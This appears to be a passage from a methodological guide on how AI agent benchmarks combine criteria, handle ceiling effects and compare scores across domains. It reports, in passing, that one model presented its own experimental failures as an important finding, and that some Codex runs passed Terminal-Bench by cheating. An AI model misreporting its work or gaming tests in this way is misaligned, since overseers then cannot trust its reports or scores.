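Asthana and colleagues also have a separate rule for acceptable work. A run needs at least 80% on the checks, an average mark of at least 2.5 and no zeros. The agents did almost equally well by this rule, with 11 acceptable runs out of 70 for o3 and 9 each for Claude and Gemini. The ban on zeros rejected no run that met the other two conditions. Asthana and colleagues keep it as a safeguard for future data, but it can never change a result, because a run with one zero can average at most 12/5, or 2.4, and so already fails the 2.5 threshold.

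### Why longer rubrics can be stricter

If criteria are independent and an agent meets each with probability $p$, its chance of meeting all $n$ is

$$P(\text{all met})=p^n$$

If an agent meets each criterion independently with probability $p=0.97$, it meets all of them in 54% of runs with 20 criteria and 5% with 100. The weighted average is 97% in both cases. To pass 54% of runs with 100 criteria, the agent would have to meet each one 99.4% of the time. Readers therefore need to know the rubric's length to interpret an all-criteria score. Extra criteria make the rule stricter only if they require something new. Splitting "states the fee and the new departure time" into two criteria leaves the result unchanged if the verifier is accurate, because the agent already had to do both.

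Verifier errors accumulate when an agent must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect agent passes only 54% of runs with 20 criteria. CL-bench, which tests learning from unfamiliar material, uses this all-criteria rule with an average of 16.6 criteria per task, so a judge with the same error rate would pass a perfect model on only about 60% of tasks.

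CL-bench also shows how the rule hides partial success. In one task, a user wanted a drone to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material and asked for a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, which didn't exist, but it left out the required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. According to Dou and colleagues, the answer met two of four criteria. It therefore scored zero on the benchmark, although averaging the criteria would have given it 50%.

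In practice, criteria are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a key file will fail many criteria at once, while an agent that reads it correctly may meet them all. Suppose that in 95% of runs the agent understands the task and meets each criterion 99.5% of the time. In the other 5% it misunderstands, and meets each only 49.5% of the time. The overall rate is still 97%, but the failures are now concentrated in a few runs:

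| Failures | All 20 criteria met | All 100 criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54% | 5% |
| Concentrated in a few runs | 86% | 58% |

On the consulting benchmark, Gemini passed 58.2% of its checks on average. If the checks were independent, it would pass all 15 or so in about 0.03% of runs, but it did so in 14.3%. Failures also cluster because some tasks were easier than others. Asthana and colleagues compare this 14.3% with the 24.0% of tasks that the best agent passed on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work with about four criteria per task. They argue that their own standard is harder to meet because the chance of passing every check drops exponentially with the number of checks. That holds for independent checks, but theirs are clearly not independent. The comparison is also out of date, since Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 75.5% on a revised version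 of APEX-Agents.

The consultants' five marks were also correlated with one another, from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution precision), with an average of about 0.60. The average mark correlated at 0.80 with the share of checks passed. Asthana and colleagues think the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities. Some of the correlation may come from runs that failed completely, and some from a halo effect, since one person gave all five marks.

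Correlation between criteria doesn't change the expected score under a weighted average, but it can be a sign that two criteria penalise the same fault, in which case the rubric author can merge them or reduce their weights. Two criteria can also be correlated because good agents tend to meet both, and then there may be nothing to fix.

### Average credit and usable work

An average score can look respectable even if none of the work is good enough to use. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

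An earlier round, in October, shows that models can fall short of that standard and still earn a lot of credit. Six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They received about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, but no human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items.

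Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure because a human who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A rubric could reasonably give credit for running the experiment and writing it up, but the main conclusion was wrong.

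Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

The lack of fully acceptable work partly reflects how Epoch chose its tasks. The team dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If a benchmark removes tasks once models can do them, its count of usable work will stay near zero even as models take over more of the job. The employee standard is also only one possible threshold. As Hong and colleagues note, work that falls short of it can still be helpful, though a person has to find and fix each mistake. Reporting the average, the number of tasks that met the standard, and any tasks removed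 because models had mastered them would be more informative.

### Success once and success every time

A model with one attempt per task may have been lucky or unlucky. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, then over $k$ runs

$$P(\text{at least one pass})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{every run passes})=p^k$$

Researchers usually write the at-least-once rate as pass@k. The creators of τ-bench introduced the every-time rate, which they write as pass^k. The two can separate agents that have the same average. Suppose one agent always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others, while a second has a 50% chance on every task:

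| Agent | One run | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes every task half of the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |

The formulas have to be applied to each task before averaging. Applying them to the overall 50% would wrongly give both agents the values in the second row.

With a limited number of runs, it is better to count groups of runs than to plug the observed pass rate into the formulas. If $c$ of $n$ runs passed, the estimates are

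$$\text{at least once}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{every time}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose an agent passes six of eight runs. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight, and 20 of them contain only passes, so the every-time estimate for three runs is 36%. Cubing the 75% pass rate would give 42%, but that method overestimates on average. The at-least-once estimate is 100%, because only two runs failed and any group of three includes a pass.

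At-least-once scores suit work where a good attempt is easy to recognise, such as writing a program that has reliable tests. They are a poor measure for customer service, where each customer gets one conversation and a wrong refund is hard to undo. The every-time rate is more useful there, though it can be very strict when combined with an all-criteria rule. An agent that independently meets each of 20 criteria 97% of the time will meet all of them in all four of four runs only 9% of the time.

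The two measures also magnify different verifier errors. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, and its errors are independent. An agent that never succeeds would have a 40% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in ten runs. If the verifier instead wrongly fails 5% of good runs, a perfect agent would have only a 60% chance of appearing to succeed in all ten.

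## Ceiling effects and scoring above the reference

A benchmark can have accurate verdicts and a sensible combining rule and still fail to rank the best agents. Suppose three agents attempt 50 of the invented airline's tasks, and all three meet every criterion on the same 48. They may differ a lot in skill, but only the other two tasks can separate their scores. This loss of information is called a ceiling effect, and it occurs when many runs or agents score at or near the maximum.

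### Four ways to lose a ranking

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the leading agents. A ceiling effect is only one possible cause:

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are near the maximum | Most runs get full marks | Count the perfect scores |
| Pass or fail is too coarse | Scores are well below 100%, but the gaps are tiny | Test whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce |
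| Credit stops at the reference | Runs of very different quality all pass | Rescore them with room above the reference |
| Faulty tasks limit the score | Scores level off, and every agent fails the same tasks | Inspect those tasks |

Points lost to faulty tasks are easy to mistake for room to improve. If 20 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect agent scores 80%. It can score higher only by guessing or remembering what the tests require, as models probably did on SWE-Bench Pro.

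But a task that every agent fails may just be hard. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 51 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that none of the top ten agents solved, and 285 that all ten solved. Before any of these agents existed, annotators had estimated how long each task would take a programmer. They expected a third of the 51 unsolved tasks to take over an hour and 14% to take under 15 minutes. Of the 285 tasks that all ten agents solved, they expected 49% to take under 15 minutes. This suggests that the unsolved tasks are hard, though a long task can also have a bad test.

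Scores can also bunch at the bottom, which is called a floor effect. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested fully reproduced any program, so an all-or-nothing score would have been zero for all of them. Lowering the pass mark to 95% of the tests hardly helped, since the best model reached it on only 3% of tasks.

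### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, express saturation as a number between 0 and 1. They compare the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ with the uncertainty in that gap. For a benchmark with $n$ items:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

An index $S$ near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The uncertainty is 0.034, so $R$ is 0.30 and $S$ is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 "high" and those of at least 0.9 "very high".

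Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of $n$ in their uncertainty formula, instead of the usual $n$, so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't automatically look unsaturated. Dividing by $n$ would lower the index for MATH-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as "low", even though $R$ would be 1.40 and a gap needs an $R$ of 1.96 to be significant at the 95% level. A low index therefore doesn't show that the top five models differ. When Akhtar and colleagues divided by $n$, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

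With that caution, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Only a few of the 60 benchmarks evaluate agents. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index when $n$ is larger. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. It also did not matter whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own.

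LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for benchmarks whose top models also score close to the attainable maximum. The index can't distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far as the maximum.

### Statistical tiers on three leaderboards

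A more direct approach is to test which agents on a leaderboard really differ. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* sorts agents into tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu go down the ranking and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. They repeatedly shuffle the agents' labels within each task to find out how large a gap chance can produce, and they correct for the number of comparisons to keep the probability of any false split at about 5%.

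By this method, the top ten agents of September 2026 formed one tier on SWE-bench Verified and one on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They formed two tiers on the desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified, based on the seven agents with results for each task. No two agents adjacent in the ranking differed significantly on any of the three benchmarks. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 3.6 points, compared with 19.2 points and three tiers two years earlier.

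The single tier on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain, because 59% of random resamples of the tasks gave two tiers. Liu and colleagues use a similar rule without correcting for multiple comparisons, and it splits the top ten after the eighth agent. The test seems sensitive enough. It would usually detect a gap of 6.3 points, and the largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points.

These agents are not near the maximum. Each solves 76% to 80% of the tasks, and together they solve 91%. The trouble is that they mostly pass and fail the same ones. To compare two agents on the same tasks, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which they disagree. If the first agent alone solves $b$ tasks and the second alone solves $c$, the difference is significant when roughly

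$$|b-c|\geq1.96\sqrt{b+c}$$

Among the top thirty agents, two ranked next to each other typically get different results on 61 tasks. One would have to win at least 15 more of these tasks than the other for the gap to be distinguishable from chance, but the typical lead is one task.

Liu and colleagues removed the tasks that the leading agents all passed or all failed. This widened the spread of the top thirty agents' scores from 8.8 points to 18.7, but still none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, because most of the removed tasks had not affected the significance test anyway. Separating typical neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 more tasks of the same kind, or about 900 if one agent won 60% of the tasks on which the two disagreed.

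Even with stricter tests, the order of neighbouring agents is mostly noise. Dong, Zhan and Hu rescored the top thirty agents with the stricter tests from SWE-ABS, and 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores changed places. Deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8 pairs. The stricter tests did help to identify a leading group, shrinking the top tier from 23 agents to 5.

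### A score with room above the reference

If a program passes by matching an expert's speed, one that is five times faster gets the same credit. More tasks or better tests would not reveal the difference, because both programs would still pass. Dong, Zhan and Hu therefore derive a graded score for tasks whose result is a positive quantity $J$, such as a speed or a contest score.

The derivation starts from two requirements. Changing the unit must not change the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio $x=J/J_{\text{base}}$, where $J_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline result. Successive improvements must also add up. If an agent doubles a program's speed and then triples it, the total credit should equal the credit for doubling plus the credit for tripling:

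$$f(xy)=f(x)+f(y)$$

The only continuous functions that satisfy this have the form $f(x)=k\log x$. Choosing $k=1/\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})$ gives the reference result $J_{\text{ref}}$ a score of exactly 1. With a floor at 0, a clip at 3 and a gate $G$, the score is

$$s=G\cdot\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

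Valid work scores 0 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it matches the reference. The gate is 1 for valid work and 0 otherwise, so a fast program that returns wrong answers scores 0. The formula also works when lower values are better. For example, if the baseline takes 60 seconds and the reference takes 30, a valid run that takes 15 seconds scores 2.

The second requirement is a value judgment. It gives as much credit for cutting a job from 60 minutes to 30 as for cutting it from 30 to 15, although the first saves twice as much time. Someone who pays for computing by the minute might reasonably prefer a linear score.

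The next table compares four scores for a task with a baseline speedup of 1 and a reference speedup of 2. The percentile is the share of earlier runs that a result beats, based on ten invented runs with speedups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 5.

| Speedup | Clipped log-ratio | Log-ratio capped at 1 | Linear | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
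| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.0 |

The capped score treats speedups of 2, 4 and 10 as equal. The linear score separates them, but a speedup of 10 on one task then counts as much as matching the reference on nine. In ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the linear score and 11% of the log-ratio score. A run's percentile depends on the other runs in the pool. Adding five runs with speedups above 10 lowers the percentile for a speedup of 4 from 0.9 to 0.6. In Dong, Zhan and Hu's data, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of pairs.

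Without the clip, a speedup of 10 would score 3.32. The clip matters much more when the reference barely beats the baseline. If the expert's speedup is 1.001, a speedup of 2 has an unclipped score of 693. One such task would have contributed a third of the total in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code optimisation. With the clip, a task can add at most $3/n$ to the average over $n$ tasks. The limit of 3 is a convention, and it affected only 4% of ALE-Bench runs. If many runs reach the limit, the reference is probably too weak and the benchmark's builders should replace it.

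Other benchmarks handle strong results differently:

- *OWE-Bench* (2026) uses a linear score and stops at an estimated ceiling for each engineering task. It acknowledges that agents may exceed some of these ceilings, and any such improvement earns nothing.
- *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a study of optimisation agents, puts the reference at 0.6 for tasks with no known best result. Better results approach 1 smoothly, so every improvement earns something, but less and less.
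- *OR-License* (2026) divides the agent's result by an expert's, so a score above 1 beats the expert. With no baseline, though, 0.9 might be impressive or might be what a trivial solution achieves.
- *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine-learning models, bounds each task's score for the same reason that the log-ratio has a clip.

### Five benchmarks rescored

Dong, Zhan and Hu rescored existing runs from five benchmarks to test whether leaving room above the reference restores a ranking. ALE-Bench's official score measures contest performance and separates the top ten models into three tiers. They then scored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became one tier. Partial credit up to the median human still gave one tier. The clipped log-ratio gave three, as did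 a score that kept pass/fail but added credit for the margin above the median human. Pass/fail scoring had therefore lost the differences among runs that beat the median human, which nearly half the runs did.

The other four benchmarks give a less consistent picture:

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Tiers, official score | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
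| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | Pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | Pass/fail | 3 | 3 | Not available |

In AlgoTune, agents try to write faster numerical programs. AlgoTune gained a tier, but a version of its saturation index that compares agents task by task fell only from 0.63 to 0.58.

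A continuous measurement does not guarantee a useful ranking. On SWE-fficiency, pass/fail separated the seven models into four tiers, and the graded score did no better. The official score is continuous but did worst. It is a harmonic mean, so very low values dominate it. For example, four speedups of 2 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of only 0.42.

On MLE-bench, where agents enter data-science competitions and pass by winning a medal, graded scoring worsened the index from 0.10 to 0.73 because a few extreme results blurred the differences between models. For competition metrics like these, which often have no natural zero, Dong, Zhan and Hu use a linear score with the same floor and clip. Scoring above the human reference could add little on METR's software tasks, since few runs beat the reference and the released data stop there anyway.

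Graded credit seems to help when many strong runs are above the pass mark, and may hurt when pass/fail still works. The clearest evidence comes from one benchmark, with a pass mark that the researchers added themselves.

### Why a higher pass mark moves the band

Raising the pass mark when every leading agent passes can help distinguish the stronger agents, but it doesn't widen the range of ability that the mark can measure. Suppose four agents always achieve speedups of 1.2, 1.8, 3 and 6. A mark of 1.5 separates the weakest agent from the rest and a mark of 5 separates the strongest, but any single mark sorts the four into at most two groups. Real agents' results vary from task to task, so a single mark can distinguish several agents whose typical results are near it. Agents far above the mark still pass nearly every task and those far below still fail nearly every task, so the mark barely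 distinguishes agents within either group.

ALE-Bench shows the same thing with real models. Dong, Zhan and Hu divided 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and counted the tiers in each group's top ten:

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass by matching the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
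| Pass by matching the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Credit capped at the reference | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Log-ratio without a clip | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Percentile among earlier runs | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The contest winner's score is a useful threshold for the best of the later models, but most models can't reach it. With that threshold, 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones scored zero on every task, so a floor effect replaced the ceiling effect. Setting each task's threshold at a level that half of the earlier models reached still left the top ten later models in one tier. Several thresholds per task worked much better because they cover several performance bands at once. A continuous score extends this approach to every level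 of performance.

With only 40 tasks, the difference between two tiers and three isn't reliable, and many of the release dates are estimates. On the 32 later models with verifiable dates, the graded score still gave three tiers and pass/fail scoring gave one. The experiment also kept the tasks fixed. A new version of a benchmark usually adds harder tasks as well as raising the standard, and the harder tasks could widen the band.

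### The Terminal-Bench re-run

Some pass/fail tests measure a useful quantity but don't report it. In the Terminal-Bench task about a slow database query, for example, the test times the agent's new query, compares the time with a limit and reports only whether the query passed. Dong, Zhan and Hu found tests of this kind in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. They found none in samples of 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and tau2-bench, though samples that small could miss them.

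They then ran 13 of the 18 tasks again, with tests that also printed the measurement. GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task three times, for a total of 156 runs. Codex had a significantly lower pass rate than the other three, which were tied.

The tied models' results could differ widely. In a task to optimise an investment portfolio calculation, all runs by the three tied models passed, but Opus's median speedup was 10.9, while the other two reached about 1.3, roughly the reference's level. In another task, where agents had to recover a machine-learning model, the median squared error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference. Of all passing runs, 69% beat the reference solution.

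These differences were much less useful for ranking the models overall. Four of the six pairs of models differed significantly on the measurements, compared with three on pass/fail. The additional pair was Opus and Gemini, and their difference was no longer significant among passing runs alone. With three attempts per task, the experiment is good evidence that pass/fail hides large differences on particular tasks, but only weak evidence about which model is better in general.

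Printing the measurements had another benefit. Two Codex runs had passed by cheating, and both produced results that stood out from the rest.

### Rubric scores at the maximum

Rubrics can reach a ceiling too. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested different ways of telling an agent about a user's preferences. Its benchmark has 47 planning tasks, and a task might involve a work deadline that conflicts with a family commitment. GPT-4o scores each plan from 0 to 1 on how well it respects the user's constraints.

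Shah compared five alternatives with the main format, which groups preferences by area of life and specifies which area takes priority. For each comparison, Shah calculated the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect and called the comparison "resolved" if the observed difference was larger.

| Model | Average score | Perfect scores, of 47 tasks | Comparisons resolved, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
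| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.710 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.828 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.954 | 35 | 2 |

Adding examples of the user's past decisions raised Llama's score by 0.094 but Claude's by only 0.002. Claude's average could have risen by at most 0.046, because it had room to improve on only 12 tasks.

The ceiling may not explain the whole pattern. A strong model might apply a stated preference correctly without an example, in which case the small gain is real. Shah looked for an effect of headroom within models as well as between them, and found only a weak correlation (0.24) between a task's headroom and the benefit of examples. Shah also warns that the detectable difference looks smallest for Claude because its scores are nearly all perfect and hardly vary, not because the benchmark measures Claude well.

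Shah concludes that the benchmark needs harder tasks, but the perfect scores are worth checking first. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored a sample of plans by Llama and GPT-4o and gave them 0.184 less on average than GPT-4o, the first judge, had. It didn't score Claude's plans, but if GPT-4o was equally lenient with those, some of the 35 perfect plans may have faults. A better judge could then recover part of the scoring range lost at the ceiling without new tasks.

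Rating scales have the same weakness. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of hypotheses that models propose, 95% to 98% of ratings in scientific domains were 4 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. When judges compared answers in pairs, the same models' scores spanned 345 to 490 points. *Before the Action* reports that rubric scoring compressed the differences by a factor of 430 to 725, but this figure divides comparison points by rating points, which have no common unit. The high ratings are convincing evidence of a ceiling without that calculation. The two methods also ranked the models somewhat differently, and the experiment doesn't show which ranking is better.

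### Choosing a remedy

**Harder tasks** are the right solution when agents really can do nearly everything in the benchmark. They take a lot of work to write, and agents may score at the floor, as in ProgramBench. They also make scores harder to compare over time. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the reports that accompanied 57 leading models and found that only about a third of the agent results could be compared with those of the same company's previous model. Running a few old agents on the new tasks helps connect scores on the two versions. On ALE-Bench, using just three such agents to link an easier half to a harder half gave results within 1 to 3 points of those from running every old model.

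Adding criteria helps only if leading agents sometimes fail them. Tkachenko and colleagues say a good rubric must leave room for future models to score higher, and they advise leaving out basic criteria that any current model would pass. A model can look for new criteria by comparing two excellent answers instead of a good one and a bad one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested this on answers near the top of the scale. The original rubric agreed with a stronger judge about which answer was better 40.3% of the time, and refining it with four pairs of excellent answers raised this to 49.2%. The gain is clear, but 49.2% is still poor for a choice between two answers. Among weaker answers, the refined rubric agreed with the judge 68.9% of the time.

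Sometimes the judge limits what a rubric can measure. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric for emotional-support conversations so that judges could count specific features. This removed 85% of the variation between strong judges' scores but hardly changed a weak judge's scores. Reporting criteria separately can reveal differences that an average hides. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over nine criteria fell by only 0.32.

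Several thresholds suit work that people can sort into levels but not measure precisely. For a query, the levels could be two, four and eight times as fast as the original. For a report, thresholds fail if judges can't reliably tell the top two levels apart. Graded credit is better when a trustworthy measurement exists, as long as a strict gate still rejects invalid work. Because graded credit also gives agents a reason to exploit the measurement, the gate has to be harder to game than an ordinary pass/fail test.

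Pairwise comparison can rank agents at either end of the scale. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reports how often an agent's work on freelance projects is at least as good as a human's, and also rates each agent from pairwise comparisons. The human rating is fixed at 1,000 and a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1, so an agent rated 600 would beat the human about 9% of the time, and one rated 500 about 5%. Success rates that low are hard to tell apart directly, but the agents can also be compared with each other. A rating doesn't measure whether the work is good enough to use, so the benchmark reports both numbers.

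Comparing transcripts may help distinguish agents even on tasks that they all pass. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated saturation by keeping only tasks that the three best models of an earlier half-year had all solved. A judge compared newer models' correct transcripts with those of earlier models, and the researchers used its choices to predict how the newer models would do on harder tasks. These predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. Predictions from scoring each transcript separately had an error of 1.01, which was not a significant improvement over the baseline.

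In the original units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. That is closer to a twofold reduction than the 5.3-fold reduction the paper describes, and the baseline was weak. The improvement was statistically clear only for coding and cybersecurity. The method also badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, so it may fail when a new kind of model makes the old tasks obsolete.

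Cost can distinguish agents that do equally good work. Among the tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Much of this difference comes from prices and how much text a model writes, so it is weak evidence of ability, but buyers will still care about it. Dong, Zhan and Hu advise reporting cost separately. When they combined cost with quality on ALE-Bench, the resulting ranking of the later models correlated negatively with their contest ratings (−0.35). Changing the weight of cost from half to double that of quality reversed 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

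### Work without a natural quantity

A rubric can give graded credit above the reference only when the task has a suitable quantity to measure. A correct refusal of a refund has none, and even on Terminal-Bench about 80% of the tasks lack one. Dong, Zhan and Hu acknowledge that their method doesn't cover professional deliverables such as those in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which have neither a simple validity check nor a single number to improve.

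An agent could double the number of sources in a written report, or the number of risks it discusses, and make the report worse. Comparing two good investment memos takes judgment, for example about which one identifies the risk that matters. For work like this, designers can write a description of each score level, have judges compare reports with each other, and report important criteria separately. None of these methods will rank the best reports reliably if judges can't tell them apart.

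## Why equal scores from different domains can mean different things

Suppose an agent scores 70% on a software-repair benchmark and 70% on a financial-analysis benchmark. In software, its patches passed the tests on 70 of 100 tasks. In finance, its reports met an average of 70% of the criteria. People tend to draw three kinds of claim from numbers like these:

| Claim | Example | What it needs besides the two scores |
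|---|---|---|
| Level | The agent is equally good at both | Evidence that 70% stands for the same ability in both domains |
| Rank | It is the best agent in both | Other agents' scores on the same tasks under the same conditions |
| Change | It improved equally in both | An earlier version's scores, and evidence that a point is worth the same in both domains |

By themselves, the two scores show only that the agent passed 70% of one set of tasks and earned 70% of the credit on another, which isn't enough to support any of these claims. The level claim is the hardest to support, and the problem arises even with a single benchmark. As Caban points out, a score of 82% doesn't show that an agent has 82% of the intended ability.

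### Tasks, verifiers and references

An agent's score depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. If the builders of the software benchmark add 50 one-line repairs that the agent always gets right, the agent's score rises from 70% (70 of 100) to 80% (120 of 150), even though the agent hasn't improved.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such differences can be. Models write reports on tasks from physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and a model judge grades them using rubrics written by professionals. GPT-5 scored 49.3% in physics and 80.0% in consulting. Every model in the study scored higher in consulting than in physics, so the consulting tasks may be easier, or their rubrics easier to satisfy. The gap could also mean that GPT-5 is much better at consulting than at physics, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

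Domains also differ in how strictly they are scored. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, in six domains. Its main procurement tasks are pass or fail, while in technology research a judge awards points for each part of a report. An agent that does most of a task correctly therefore gets no credit on those procurement tasks but most of the credit in research. When an agent has to meet every criterion, the number of criteria also affects how hard it is to pass.

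Two domains can have the same observed pass rate, such as 70%, but quite different true pass rates, because verifiers make errors and their error rates depend on the domain. When Wang, Jung and colleagues compared the verdicts of ProfBench's judge with experts' labels, the judge had a macro F1 of 89.5 in physics and only 68.9 in chemistry.

Domains can also differ in the score an agent can get without any skill. A do-nothing agent, for example, passed more than a third of tau-bench's airline tasks. In one of AlphaEval's human-resources tasks, the agent picks 6 of 24 applicants, and its score is the F1 between its list and the company's real interview decisions. If the company interviewed six people, picking at random would score 25% on average, whereas random edits to a broken program would almost never fix it.

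When a task is scored against one recruiter's choices, even a competent professional may not get full marks. If a second recruiter would have chosen only four of the same six applicants, that recruiter would score 67% on this task. The best score by any agent across the human-resources tasks was 38.9, the lowest best score of the six domains, but it is hard to judge how poor that is without knowing what another recruiter would score. Lu, Xu and colleagues say that scoring every task from 0 to 1 enables comparison across domains. The shared range makes it possible to average the scores, but the same score can still mean different things in different domains.

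*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) has a good example of similar numbers with very different meanings. A coding agent attempts scientific tasks and can use specialist models, which other researchers trained for one narrow job each. These are the average scores on three of the tasks:

| Task | Agent | Language model alone | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
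| Astronomy questions | 0.685 | 0.967 | 0.671 |
| Finding the DNA regions where genes are switched on | 0.625 | −0.030 | 0.746 |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 0.628 | 0.000 | 0.735 |

On the RNA task, 0.628 is a good result, because the language model can do nothing by itself and the specialist reaches 0.735. On the astronomy questions, 0.685 is a bad result, because the language model would have done far better by answering the questions itself, but the agent used the weaker specialist in 99.8% of all runs. The three tasks also don't all use the same measure, since the first score is a share of correct answers and the second is a kind of correlation.

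These averages also leave out runs that never finished. The agent finished 95% of its astronomy runs and 62% of its RNA runs. If unfinished runs counted as zero, the scores would be about 0.65 for astronomy and 0.39 for RNA.

### What the agent receives

Wiedmann and colleagues wanted to know how much an agent's score depends on the way people set it up. They varied five settings:

- the information supplied, from the bare task to a full recipe for solving it
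- the size of the language model (three versions of Qwen3.5)
- whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps
- the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes)
- how strongly the prompt told it to check its answer

They tried all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. To measure a setting's effect, they took the gap between the average scores at its best and worst levels, and divided it by the usual variation between repeated runs of one configuration:

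| Setting | DNA task | Galaxy-distance task | RNA task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
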